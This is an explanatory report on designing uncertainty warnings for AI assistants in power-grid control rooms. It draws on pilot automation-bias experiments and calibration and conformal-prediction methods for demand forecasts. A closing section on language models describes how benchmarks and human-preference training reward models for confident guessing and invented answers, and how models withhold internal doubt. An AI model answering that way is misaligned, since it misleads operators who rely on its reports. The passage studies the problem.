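An immediate suggestion helped when it was good and did harm when it was poor. A later NASA report, *An empirical evaluation of graphical interfaces to support flight planning*, describes one design as causing four times as many pilots to accept a poor route, based on four of ten pilots in one group and one of ten in the other. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 30 percent of the time, so the experiment is better evidence of how pilots go wrong than of how often they do.

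Nine of the ten pilots who received the suggestion examined more than one kind of route in detail, compared with five of those who had to sketch their own. Several of the ten considered a western route but rejected it only because of moderate turbulence at some altitudes near the end. They then accepted the computer's route because they had no other, without examining the storms on either side of it as critically. Some said afterwards that the western route was better. In a control room, a record of whether the operator "considered alternatives" would not have revealed a problem with most of these decisions.

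The earlier cost comparison assumed that operators always follow advice given without a warning. Six of the ten pilots rejected such advice even though they weren't warned, so that assumption was too pessimistic for experts with time to look at a map. But rejecting the advice had drawbacks. Some pilots without computer-generated routes needed six attempts to settle on one, and one of them flew all the way around the storms to the east, using 24 percent more fuel than on the more reasonable western route.

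Whether to show a suggestion at once depends on how often it will be good and how much harm a bad one does. In these two cases, showing it at once led four more pilots in ten to the good route and three more in ten to the poor one. If following a bad suggestion were as harmful as missing a good one, showing suggestions at once would be worthwhile if more than 43 percent of them were good. If following a bad one were ten times as harmful, the figure would rise to 88 percent. A grid assistant's share of good suggestions might easily exceed that on ordinary days and fall far below it in an ice storm.

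The NASA report *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. Smith (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, draws on both groups and concludes that a recommendation shown early in a person's own evaluation affects how they assess the situation as well as which solution they choose. A warning added afterwards may therefore come too late, because the operator has already started to see the problem the way the recommendation implies.

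### Pilots shown changing confidence

Showing operators an assistant's confidence can improve their decisions if that confidence changes with the situation. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a motion flight simulator. A neural network helped them detect and respond to ice on the aircraft. All the pilots knew how reliable the aid was overall, and half also saw its continually updated confidence.

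The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. If the display had only discouraged them from using the aid, they would have lost its good advice along with the bad, and we would have no reason to expect fewer stalls. This is the clearest evidence here that a warning can help operators judge when to rely on an aid, rather than just making them use it less.

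Being willing to reverse a decision may matter as much on a grid. In the ice-storm example, if the measured flows after switching do not match the assistant's predictions, the assistant should immediately lower its confidence and the display should prompt the operator to reconsider. The operator could then reverse the switching if the breaker still works and the old layout is still safe.

But the experiment does not show what happens when the displayed confidence is wrong. An overconfident display, like the assistant's in the earlier calibration example, would give operators a reason to ignore their own doubts.

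People can also trust a tool the right amount and still be misled by it. In *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, participants successfully adjusted their trust to the reliability of a route-planning aid but still performed worse when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that participants may have *anchored* on the wrong answer, meaning they started from it and did not move far enough away. This is a reason to measure operators' decisions as well as their stated trust. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes one way to connect the two, which is to ask people how much they trust the tool after each problem, then check whether high trust leads them to accept wrong advice on the next problem and low trust leads them to reject right advice. Only a test of this kind would show whether TenneT's trust score of 69 is too high or too low for a storm.

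### False alarms and missed alarms

After many false alarms, operators respond late or not at all, a problem known as *alarm fatigue*. After alarms have missed real problems, operators watch the raw measurements more closely, which makes them safer but leaves less attention for other work. ACAT's repeated recommendations to shed load affected the one engineer who tested it much as false alarms would, though his complaints about the tool went well beyond load shedding.

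When dangerous conditions are rare, even a low error rate can make most alarms false. Suppose an assistant checks every five minutes whether conditions are unfamiliar, or about 105,000 times a year, and wrongly raises an alarm on 1 percent of checks. The operators would receive about 1,050 false alarms a year, nearly three a day. If the assistant also raised one correct alarm for each of two dangerous storms that year, only about one alarm in 500 would be genuine. Operators who learned to dismiss the alarms would be right almost every time, but they would also dismiss the warnings of both storms.

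A graded alarm can reduce this problem. The assistant could show mild novelty only as a change of colour beside its recommendation and keep the audible alarm for severe cases. If the audible alarm sounded wrongly on one check in 10,000 and caught one of the two storms, operators would hear about a dozen alarms a year, one of them genuine. The other storm would produce only the change of colour, which a busy operator could overlook. An attention budget forces designers to make this trade-off openly, because they must decide how many alarms to allow before deciding which conditions should trigger one.

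The harm from a false alarm also depends on what operators must do in response. Operators may tolerate a false alarm every week if it only requires a one-minute power-flow check. They would lose patience much sooner with one that withdraws all recommendations and hands them the decision.

### Taking over after monitoring

An operator who has been watching an assistant work knows less about the state of the grid than one who has been making the decisions. The watching operator may not know which lines are close to their limits, which remedies have already failed, or why the assistant chose the current layout. When the assistant defers, this operator has to make the decision, often at the worst moment.

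Laboratory comparisons suggest that the danger of an automated aid depends on how much it does. In a supervisory task, people had trouble returning to manual control after using the most highly automated of three aids, but complacency and automation bias appeared with less automated aids too. Leaving the final decision to the operator may therefore preserve some of the skill needed to take over, but it does not stop the operator from accepting bad advice. Swissgrid's move from a recommender to an autopilot would probably make it harder for operators to return to manual control, although correcting small imbalances is routine work and much simpler than managing a damaged grid.

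The ACAT trial gives a rough idea of how long a decision takes without this handicap. The engineer's first unaided solutions took about 5 to 10 minutes, and three of the seven took longer than the nine-minute limit that ERCOT faced in 2021. He was new to the test network, so an experienced operator on a familiar grid might be much faster. On the other hand, each scenario had a single fault, and he was already paying attention when it began.

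Suppose an operator in the ice storm needs 8 minutes to find a remedy and 3 to carry it out, and line B will be in danger in 12 minutes. An operator who has followed events closely will finish with a minute to spare, but one who first needs 4 minutes to catch up will finish 3 minutes too late. If the assistant is going to defer to the operator, it should therefore do so when conditions first become unfamiliar, not after its own options have run out. It should also provide a short summary of the overloaded lines and the actions already tried, which could save some of those 4 minutes.

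Control rooms can also keep operators in practice by switching the recommender off for part of an ordinary shift, or by asking operators to choose a remedy before seeing the assistant's. Both would take some time and might cost some money on the day. The second would also show how often operators are right on their own, which a company needs to know to judge whether deferring to the assistant is sensible.

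### Comparing forms of warning

A general caution, such as a line on every screen saying that the advice may be wrong, is the weakest form of warning. It looks the same on a mild evening and in an ice storm, so it doesn't help the operator tell good advice from bad. At best, it makes the operator less likely to accept either. McGuirl and Sarter told some pilots only the aid's overall reliability, which is slightly better than a general caution because it includes a figure, and those pilots had more stalls than the pilots who saw the figure change.

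A changing confidence score has the best experimental support, but it helps only if it is calibrated in unfamiliar conditions. An operator who reads "40 percent" knows to be careful but not what to do next, or whether to doubt the forecast, the grid model or the proposed switching. A graded alarm has the same limits and also requires choosing the cutoffs between grades, but an operator with dozens of screens can read it at a glance.

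A stated reason can direct the operator to a check, such as the power-flow study in the earlier example of a useful warning. A note that "the forecast is using meters from areas without power" would give the operator a reason to ignore a forecast of falling demand. The participants in *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning* understood a simple written explanation better than a flowchart or annotated tables, and preferred it, but they still performed worse when the aid was wrong. Since a clear explanation of how an aid works is not enough, the reason has to describe what is wrong with the advice in this case and be short enough to read in seconds.

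Showing operators the problem and several alternatives before a preferred answer addresses the anchoring that Smith found. GridOptions already does this for planning. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) argues for similar "forward" support for pilots choosing an alternative airport, in which the AI helps with each stage of the pilot's reasoning instead of starting with an answer the pilot must work backwards to check. But alternatives take time to compare, and the pilots who had to find their own routes to Joliet often missed the best one. An operator with an hour available would probably do well to see the line loadings and the violation first and then the options, but if only three minutes were left, a single prepared action with a stated reason for doubt would be more useful.

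None of these experiments compared all five forms on the same people. For the ice storm, the most defensible choice seems to be a stated reason with a specific check, plus a graded alarm to attract attention. Neither needs an exact probability, but the assistant could add one once engineers have shown that it is lower when the assistant is wrong.

### Whether the results apply to grid operators

A grid company could object that airline pilots and laboratory volunteers are a poor guide to certified operators, who train for emergencies and follow written procedures. This objection is strong for the volunteers, because people with no experience of a task know little that would help them reject bad advice, and they lose nothing if they are wrong.

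Like grid operators, the pilots were licensed professionals who trained for emergencies. Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between a pilot's experience and performance in the study, and McGuirl and Sarter's participants were instructors. Doctors seem to be vulnerable as well. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* illustrates automation bias with a study of 27 radiologists who read mammograms with an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to be wrong on some of them. Experts have better grounds for rejecting bad advice, but they may still follow it.

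A stronger version of the objection is that grid operators may trust their tools too little. ACAT's participant trusted his manual more than the recommender, and Swissgrid's operators initially preferred their own judgement. Adding a warning to a tool that operators already distrust would mostly stop them from using its good advice. Their distrust may reflect the quality of the tools as much as the culture of control rooms. An expert saw at once that ACAT's frequent calls for load shedding looked wrong, while the eastern route to San Antonio looked reasonable on the map. As recommenders improve, more of their remaining mistakes will probably look reasonable, as the eastern route did, and operators who have grown used to good advice will have less reason to question it.

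Control rooms also differ from cockpit experiments in that grid operators work in teams and can telephone neighbouring companies, so a colleague may catch a mistake. But the operators in Ohio had colleagues and telephones and still did not combine their reports. The ACAT trial did not test teamwork because one man filled all the roles, partly because of COVID restrictions. TenneT also tested its operators one at a time.

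Research in nuclear power shows how to test the objection. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, ran three large experiments on control-room tasks with novices, then tested the findings on formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator. A grid company could test warnings the same way, using students to rule out the forms that clearly fail and its few available operators to test the rest. It could also study daily use. *Between Compliance and Complexity* analyses how ambulance dispatchers use a system that assigns vehicles to emergencies. Records of daily use show what people do when the consequences are real, but a grid's records will contain very few storms. The company would still need a simulator to test how operators respond to the wrong recommendations that matter most, mixed in with good ones so that operators cannot guess which they are seeing.

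## Measuring whether forecasting models know when they are unreliable

Pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's study made better decisions when they could see the aid's confidence change. A grid operator would benefit in the same way only if an assistant's confidence fell when its advice got worse. Engineers can test this by comparing the assistant's stated uncertainty with what happened. Most of the evidence comes from forecasting, because a measured outcome follows every forecast. It is much harder to find out whether a switching plan the operator rejected would have worked.

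### Scoring a stated probability

Take an assistant that gives the probability of a line overloading in the next hour. To measure its calibration, engineers group its predictions by stated probability and count how often an overload followed in each group. The *expected calibration error* averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |stated probability in group b − observed frequency in group b|

Here group b holds n_b of the N predictions. If the assistant gave a 10 percent chance of overload 800 times and overloads followed 80 times, that group's forecasts are exact. If it gave a 60 percent chance 200 times and overloads followed 100 times, those forecasts are 10 points too high. The error across both groups is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.

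An assistant can have a low calibration error without being useful. Overloads followed 180 of these 1,000 predictions, so an assistant that always predicted 18 percent would have an error of zero but give operators no idea which hours were dangerous. The *Brier score* shows the difference between the two assistants. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for an overload and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and the first assistant scores 0.124, while the one that always predicts 18 percent scores 0.148.

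### Scoring a forecast interval

Demand forecasters often give an interval instead of a single figure. A 90 percent interval should contain the actual demand 90 percent of the time, and the share of outcomes that fall inside is its *coverage*. Widening the interval can raise coverage, so researchers also report the average width.

The *pinball loss* scores one edge of an interval at a time. If a forecast gives demand a 95 percent chance of staying below 131,000 megawatts and demand reaches 136,000, the loss is 0.95 × 5,000 = 4,750. If demand is only 126,000, the loss is 0.05 × 5,000 = 250. The first loss is 19 times the second, just as a shortage costs 19 times as much as a surplus in the earlier example. Combining the pinball losses for all probability levels gives the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, which scores the whole forecast distribution.

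All of these scores are usually averages over a long test period, and a 72-hour storm takes up only 0.8 percent of the 8,760 hours in a year. A 99 percent interval is allowed to miss in 1 percent of hours, or about 87 a year. It could miss in every hour of the storm and in 15 other hours that year and still meet its target.

*Local Matters* (Sanchela and Anand, 2026) shows the same problem in wind-power forecasts. A neural network's intervals covered 90.2 percent of outcomes over 1,000 time steps, but only 54.7 percent in selected 24-hour windows. The researchers chose those windows to illustrate failure, so the lower figure doesn't describe a typical day, but operators have to manage the grid on bad days too. Such failures matter more when reliability targets are stricter. According to *Adaptive Probabilistic Forecasting of Electricity (Net-)Load* (de Vilmarest, Browell and colleagues, 2023),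 Great Britain sizes its reserves to be sufficient in all but four hours a year, so a single 72-hour failure would use up 18 years of that allowance.

Engineers can look for such failures by breaking the average down. *Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting using Context-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports coverage by hour of the day and shows that standard methods missed badly in the early morning and evening. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) counts the longest run of consecutive misses. On half-hourly demand in New South Wales, six methods had similar coverage, between 92.7 and 95 percent, but their longest runs ranged from one miss to seven. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) tested intervals on daily demand in Victoria, Australia. It advises planners to check how often and how far demand exceeds the upper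 edge on high-demand days before using the intervals to set reserves.

None of this creates more storms to test on. The 72 hours of one storm have the same weather and mostly the same forecast errors, so they are closer to one observation than to 72.

### Temperature scaling

*Temperature scaling* is one of the simplest ways to repair overconfidence. The temperature is a number in a formula borrowed from physics and has nothing to do with the weather. A model that chooses among several answers gives each a raw score z and converts the scores into probabilities. Engineers divide every score by the same number T first:

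p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

Temperature scaling divides a model's scores by a number, T, before converting them to probabilities. T is chosen to give the best probabilities on data the model did not train on. If T is above 1, all the probabilities move closer together. For example, if two answers have scores of 2.2 and 0, the model gives the first a 90 percent chance. If answers with that confidence are right only 75 percent of the time, setting T to 2 lowers the probability to 75 percent.

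The method assumes that the model will be as overconfident in future as it was on the data used to choose T. In a storm, an answer with the same two scores might be right only 60 percent of the time, but the assistant would still state 75 percent. A larger T would correct the stated confidence during storms but make the assistant far too cautious the rest of the time.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested this on classification problems by making the test data less and less like the training data. Calibration worsened as the data shifted. Temperature scaling worked well on familiar data but not under larger shifts, where methods that average over several models stayed better calibrated.

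### Ensembles

An *ensemble* is a group of models trained for the same task from different random starting points. Each gives a forecast and a variance, which is the square of its typical error. Engineers then combine them:

total variance = average of the models' variances + variance of their forecasts

The first term mostly reflects aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. If each model predicts a typical error of 2,000 megawatts and their forecasts differ by about 500 on an ordinary evening, the combined typical error is 2,062. If the forecasts differ by 3,000 in severe cold, the combined error rises to 3,606 and the operator sees a wider interval.

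Disagreement between models can reveal unreliable forecasts if the models disagree in conditions their training data don't cover. But they usually learn from the same records and receive the same inputs. When an ice storm cuts off thousands of homes and the meters show demand falling, five models may all predict a quiet night and agree closely. Averaging can't correct an error that they share. If their forecasts range from 125,000 to 129,000 megawatts, no weighted average of them can reach 136,000. *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation* (Wang, Goude and Yao, 2026) makes this point about combined demand forecasts and addresses it by adding corrections learned from recent errors.

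Debnath and Mia (2026), in *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids*, use a related method, running their network 100 times on each input with random changes inside it. The more the results vary, the wider the forecast interval. They tested it on demand data from PJM, ERCOT, Germany, France and Great Britain. Its 90 percent intervals covered 89.6 percent of outcomes in heatwaves and 90.1 percent in cold snaps, compared with 64.7 and 67.2 percent for an older kind of network built to give single-figure forecasts. Its CRPS on PJM data was 7.4 percent lower than that of an ensemble of five networks.

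Although these numbers look excellent, they are weak evidence of performance in an unprecedented storm. The heatwaves and cold snaps made up 6.2 to 9.8 percent of the test hours, so most of them were ordinary bad weather. Debnath and Mia also describe Winter Storm Uri as part of the test data, but their test period starts in January 2022. Uri struck in February 2021, during the period they used to fit the calibration step.

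Some kinds of model start out better calibrated than others. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) compares *foundation models*, which learn from large collections of other time series before they see the local data, with models trained for the task. When the foundation models gave a level that demand should fall below with a certain probability, demand fell below it that often, to within 2 percentage points. Deep networks that used weather data were the least reliable. These results are a good reason to start with a foundation model for ordinary days, but the comparison doesn't test what happens when demand suddenly behaves differently.

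### Measuring distance from the training data

The methods so far adjust the forecast's own uncertainty. A separate detector can ignore the forecast and ask how far tonight's inputs are from the training data. A common measure is the *Mahalanobis distance*:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of current measurements, μ is their average in the training data, and Σ describes how much they vary and how they move together. Accounting for how they move together lets the detector catch unusual combinations of individually familiar values.

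Suppose the detector checks only winter temperature and demand, which have a correlation of −0.8 because demand rises as temperature falls. On a cold evening, temperature is 2 standard deviations below average and demand is 1.6 above, which gives d² = 4. If an ice storm has cut off customers, demand might be 1.6 standard deviations below average at the same temperature. Neither reading is remarkable on its own, but d² is now 32. A threshold of 6 would flag 5 percent of ordinary readings if the training data follow a bell curve. With that threshold, the detector flags the second evening but not the first.

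A detector that runs every five minutes makes 288 checks a day, so a 5 percent false-alarm rate would produce about 14 false warnings a day (288 × 0.05 = 14.4). Limiting false warnings to one a week would require a rate of 1 in 2,016, or about 0.05 percent, and the higher threshold would miss some storms that the lower one catches. Engineers could instead require three flags in a row. If the checks were independent, this would cut false warnings to about one a month but delay real ones by ten minutes. In practice, conditions barely change in five minutes, so false flags cluster and the improvement would be smaller. Because of this clustering, most of the 14 warnings might come from a single unusual hour, and the display should group them into one alarm.

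Distance helps only if the measurements include whatever makes the storm different. A detector without ice thickness among its inputs might register only −1 °C and light wind, and classify the conditions as ordinary. Relying on distance also assumes that forecasts get worse as it increases, which isn't always true. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) found that AI forecasts beat physics-based ones in conditions beyond the historical record. A detector would have been right to flag that heat as unfamiliar, but an operator who then discarded the AI forecast would have been left with a worse one.

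*Trust Issues* (2020) concludes that, for tables of medical data, a model's own uncertainty isn't a reliable way to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Grid measurements are also mostly tables of numbers, so the result is a reason to test a forecasting model's uncertainty carefully before relying on it in place of a separate detector.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* sizes an interval from a model's past errors. It works with any forecaster:

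1. Set aside m past cases that the model did not train on.
2. Record the size of the model's error in each case.
3. For a target coverage of 1 − α, sort the errors and take the one in position (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. Give the next forecast as the model's figure plus or minus q.

With 99 past days and a 90 percent target, q is the 90th smallest error. If q is 3,000 megawatts and the forecast is 127,000, the interval runs from 124,000 to 130,000. PJM's actual peak of 136,000 in Winter Storm Elliott would have been 6,000 megawatts above the interval. A 99 percent interval would use the largest of the 99 errors, and a target above 99 percent would need more than 99 past days.

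The method guarantees at least the target coverage without assuming that errors follow a bell curve. It does assume *exchangeability*, which means that the new case could equally well have appeared anywhere among the past ones. A record storm breaks this assumption. Keeping a separate set of past errors for each type of storm partly fixes this. *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026), a study of power cuts caused by weather, considers guarantees of this kind, but it assigns the type of storm from reports written afterwards. An operator would have to guess the type while the storm was still approaching.

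*Adaptive* conformal prediction drops the assumption and reacts to misses. After each outcome it updates α:

α_next = α_now + γ × (α_target − miss)

A miss counts as 1 and a hit as 0, and γ sets how fast α adjusts. Each miss lowers α, which widens the next interval. Over t forecasts, the share of misses is guaranteed to be within (0.9 + γ) / (γt) of a 10 percent target, however the data change. With γ = 0.005, that is about 2 percentage points over a year of hourly forecasts. Over a 72-hour storm, the formula gives 251 points, which is too wide to guarantee anything.

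Suppose every error in those 72 hours of the storm is larger than any error used to size the intervals. Each miss lowers α by 0.0045, so the method misses 23 times in a row before α falls from 0.1 to below zero. It then gives an infinitely wide interval, which cannot miss, and α slowly recovers until the next miss. The method misses in 28 of the 72 hours and gives an infinite interval in the other 44. The operator never gets a usable forecast, though an infinite interval is at least an honest way of deferring. With a larger γ, the method reacts sooner, but a few chance misses on a normal day can then produce infinite intervals too. One adaptive method in the New South Wales test had an infinite average width even though its typical interval had a reasonable width.

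Sanchela and Anand proposed giving more weight to misses that come in clusters, and they report that this improves coverage in short windows on nine energy datasets. The method still can't adjust until the first misses have occurred. The delay is longer for day-ahead forecasts, because the forecaster issues 24 hourly intervals before the first one can be checked.

Updating helps with slower changes. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) tested forecasts at a facility where use had risen in mid-May, about 61 percent of the way through the training period. One model's 90 percent intervals covered 82.4, 73.9 and 63.4 percent of outcomes in three forecasting tasks. An online correction raised these to 87.9, 87.9 and 87.3 percent. The same correction made a second model's already wide intervals about 16 percent wider for the day-ahead task and changed coverage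 by less than a percentage point.

### Sudden drops in electricity demand

Taquet, Blot and colleagues (2022), in *MAPIE*, tested conformal-type intervals on a sudden change. They used hourly demand in Victoria from January 1 to February 23, 2014, and trained a model on all but the last week, with temperature and the previous five hours' demand as inputs. They then subtracted 2,000 megawatts from the demand data starting on February 22. Intervals based only on the old errors stopped covering the outcomes. Intervals updated with new errors widened, but about a day late, which is a third of a 72-hour storm, because the method needed enough large errors to change its estimate.

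The 2020 lockdowns were a real test on a larger scale. De Vilmarest and colleagues forecast demand, net of local wind and solar output, in 14 British regions, and total demand in seven US cities. Their method also learns from each new outcome, though it does not use conformal prediction. One part updates the central forecast and another updates the levels around it. The table gives a scaled CRPS, for which lower is better. Scores are comparable within each row but not between Britain and the US.

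| Test | Nothing updated | Central forecast updated | Both updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2019 | 0.231 | 0.206 | 0.202 |
| Britain, 2020 | 0.338 | 0.214 | 0.201 |
| Britain, 2021 | 0.454 | 0.217 | 0.209 |
| US cities, 2020 | 0.319 | 0.230 | 0.094 |
| US cities, 2021 | 0.539 | 0.391 | 0.094 |

In Britain, updating only the central forecast recovered most of the loss. In the US cities, it left the intervals badly wrong, and updating both parts cut the 2020 score by more than half compared with that. The fully updated model was also better calibrated in the British test, where its stated levels came much closer than the fixed model's to how often demand exceeded them.

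Yearly averages, though, are a weak guide to the first days of a lockdown, which most resemble a storm. The fixed model also did worse in 2021 than in 2020, so some of its error came from slow changes in demand that had little to do with the first shock. Wang and colleagues separated out the 56 days of the first French lockdown in their test of national demand. Over the full two years, their corrections lowered the typical error by 34.7 percent compared with reweighting the same seven forecasts without corrections. They tested only single-figure forecasts, so the result does not measure calibration. They note that retraining could not have helped immediately because it needs data from after the change.

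### AdaCNP and extreme days

Unlike a lockdown, a storm may end before a forecaster can learn from its mistakes. In *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change*, Hu, Ma and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to make better use of the few similar days already in the records. Their model, AdaCNP, compares the day ahead with past days and gives the most similar ones more weight. It produces a central forecast and a variance for each of the next 24 hours.

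They tested it on eight years of PJM data and on a second North American dataset, labelled ISO-NE, from 1985 to 1992. The inputs included past demand, weather and the calendar. The rivals were three related neural networks (CNP, ANP and NP) and a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method that did very poorly on PJM data. The abstract reports a squared error 22 percent lower than the best rival's in extreme periods. The printed results show a smaller gain:

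| Measure (lower is better) | AdaCNP | CNP, the closest rival |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, PJM | 0.95 ± 0.09 | 0.99 ± 0.11 |
| Squared error, ISO-NE | 0.10 ± 0.01 | 0.11 ± 0.01 |
| Negative log-likelihood, PJM | −0.92 | −0.89 |
| Negative log-likelihood, ISO-NE | −1.33 | −1.32 |
| Pinball loss, PJM | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Pinball loss, ISO-NE | 0.012 | 0.013 |

These squared errors are about 4 and 9 percent lower than CNP's, and both gaps are within the stated margins. The two models have almost the same *negative log-likelihood*, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to what happened and so partly tests calibration. Hu and colleagues give no coverage figures. They praise AdaCNP's intervals on three example days for being suitably tight, but a tight interval on an extreme day is good only if demand stays inside it, and three days are too few to establish that it does.

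The AdaCNP study compared each day's demand curve with those of the seven days before and after, and classed the days that differed most as extreme. A public holiday could qualify. No detector could use this rule during a storm, because the rule requires the following week's demand. AdaCNP may well be a slightly better forecaster on unusual days, but the study does not show that the model's stated uncertainty is accurate on those days.

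Yu and Tang (2025), in *Prediction of the Conditional Probability Densities of Time Interval Extrema*, take a different approach. They argue that a model trained on every hour mostly learns about ordinary ones, and they fit a distribution to the peaks alone. For a peak y it has the form:

P(peak ≤ y) = exp(−(1 + ξ(y − μ)/σ)^(−1/ξ))

The location μ and scale σ act roughly like an average and a spread, and the shape ξ sets how quickly very high peaks become unlikely. In Yu and Tang's case study, the method kept 38 percent less generating capacity on standby over a year than an industry method while meeting the same risk requirement. It can still fail in a storm, because its answer depends heavily on ξ. With μ at 120,000 megawatts and σ at 4,000, the chance of a peak above 136,000 is 1.8 percent if ξ is close to 0 and 5.2 percent if ξ is 0.2. Yu and Tang note that ξ is the hardest of the three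 to estimate.

### Familiar inputs with new consequences

The French lockdown began on March 17, 2020, an ordinary working Tuesday in the calendar, so a detector that monitored only calendar and weather data would have had no basis for raising an alarm. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) describes how forecasting models that relied on such data missed the sudden change in demand. *Impact of COVID-19 lockdown in short-term load forecasting* (López, Valero and Senabre, 2025) reports a similar loss of accuracy in Spain.

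A detector of unfamiliar inputs can reveal a change in how often each input X occurs, but not a change in P(Y | X), the chance of each outcome Y given that input. *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* (Oancea, 2026) points out that giving more weight to past cases with similar inputs doesn't correct for a change in P(Y | X), because those cases show the old relationship between inputs and outcomes.

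A storm can do the same thing at a smaller scale. A reading of −1 °C is familiar, but it has different consequences when the lines already carry 30 millimetres of ice. A breaker that has opened a hundred times may fail to open because it has frozen.

The only general defence is to check forecasts against outcomes. If misses were independent, a well-calibrated 90 percent interval would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of missing five given hours in a row. They aren't independent, so the true chance is higher, but five straight misses are still a good reason to warn the operator. Outcomes from elsewhere can also help. Obst and colleagues used the change in demand in Italy, which had locked down earlier, to anticipate the change in France. A grid company could do the same with a storm that reaches its neighbour first. For a switching recommendation, though, the first bad outcome may be the overload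 that the assistant was supposed to prevent.

### Simple checks

An engineer might reasonably ask whether a control room needs any of this mathematics, since three simple checks would cover many cases: whether the weather is outside the historical range, whether any measurements are missing or stale, and whether the assistant disagrees with a physics model.

The range check has the best support. Going by MISO's account of Winter Storm Elliott, it would have raised an alarm before the storm. Debnath and Mia's rule is almost as simple and defines a cold snap as three or more days in a row with minimum temperatures in the coldest 5 percent for that month. During Winter Storm Uri, temperatures fell about 8 °C below that threshold. Applied to a weather forecast, the rule could give a warning before the cold arrives.

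That threshold is too sensitive to use as an alarm, however. Together with the matching rule for heat, it flagged at least 6.2 percent of test hours, or more than 500 hours a year. An alarm that went off only for temperatures outside the whole record would sound much less often. In a stable climate, the chance that next winter sets a new record low is 1 in 4 with three years of data, as PJM's models had, and 1 in 41 with forty years. Checking 20 unrelated measurements against three years of data would still turn up about five new record lows a year, so engineers should choose a few measurements that matter and use the longest archive they can get.

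Missing measurements are easy to detect if the check runs before the forecasting software fills the gaps, which it commonly does before the model sees the data. Debnath and Mia's software replaces up to six missing hours of demand with a straight line. It also treats readings far from the recent norm as errors and replaces them. Both steps are sensible when preparing years of training data, but in a live assistant they could hide a failed sensor, or the storm itself, from any check that runs afterwards.

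When a physics check disagrees with a forecasting model, the assistant should report the disagreement to the operator and not automatically side with the physics, because the disagreement shows only that one of the two is wrong. The mismatches in MISO's state estimator during the 2003 blackout are the best example of a physics check working, but the AI forecasts of record heat were better than the physics-based ones.

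Nobody has measured what share of bad forecasts these checks would catch, and the evidence for them comes from a handful of storms and one blackout. They are still worth having because they take little effort to run and an operator can immediately see why one was triggered. None of them would have been triggered on the first morning of the French lockdown, when anyone who had seen the news could have said the forecast was in doubt. Operators should therefore also be able to switch on the warning manually.

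## Language-model assistants: admitting ignorance and checking answers

A demand forecast can come with an interval, and engineers can later check whether actual demand fell inside it. A language model answers in sentences, which can read just as fluently when nothing supports them. An operator therefore can't tell from the wording whether a claim such as "line B can carry the extra flow" is reliable. Developers can train the model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the information, or add software that checks its answers and blocks any that fail.

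### Why a model guesses

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace confident false answers to two stages of training. In the first stage, a model learns the patterns in a large body of text, but some facts follow no pattern. If somebody's birthday appears only once in the text, the model has little basis for telling the right date from 364 wrong ones, yet it has learned that people normally answer such a question with a date. Their result implies that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model will get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong after this stage. Facts about grid equipment can be just as arbitrary, such as which breaker at a particular substation tends to stick in the cold.

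In the second stage, developers refine the model and compare it with others on benchmarks. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer confident answers, so training on their preferences can also reward a model for inventing a plausible answer instead of admitting doubt.

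Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and charging t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the threshold in the earlier reject-option example, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A control room could set a high t for switching advice and a low one for summarising the shift log.

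Training models to reason at length had not made them reliable at admitting ignorance as of 2025. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, which included questions with false premises, missing details and outdated information. Reasoning training made abstention, or declining to answer, worse by 24 percent on average, even in mathematics and science. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models often had internal information about whether a problem was solvable but did not express it in their answers. This is mildly encouraging, because better training might bring that information out.

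### Rewarding calibrated confidence

One training method asks the model for a confidence q along with each answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the version by Damani and colleagues at MIT, which uses this reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the second term is the Brier score from the section on calibration. At 90 percent confidence, a right answer gets a reward of 0.99 and a wrong one gets −0.81. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when the model states q = p, and it is then p². The model therefore gets a higher average reward both by stating its confidence accurately and by being right more often.

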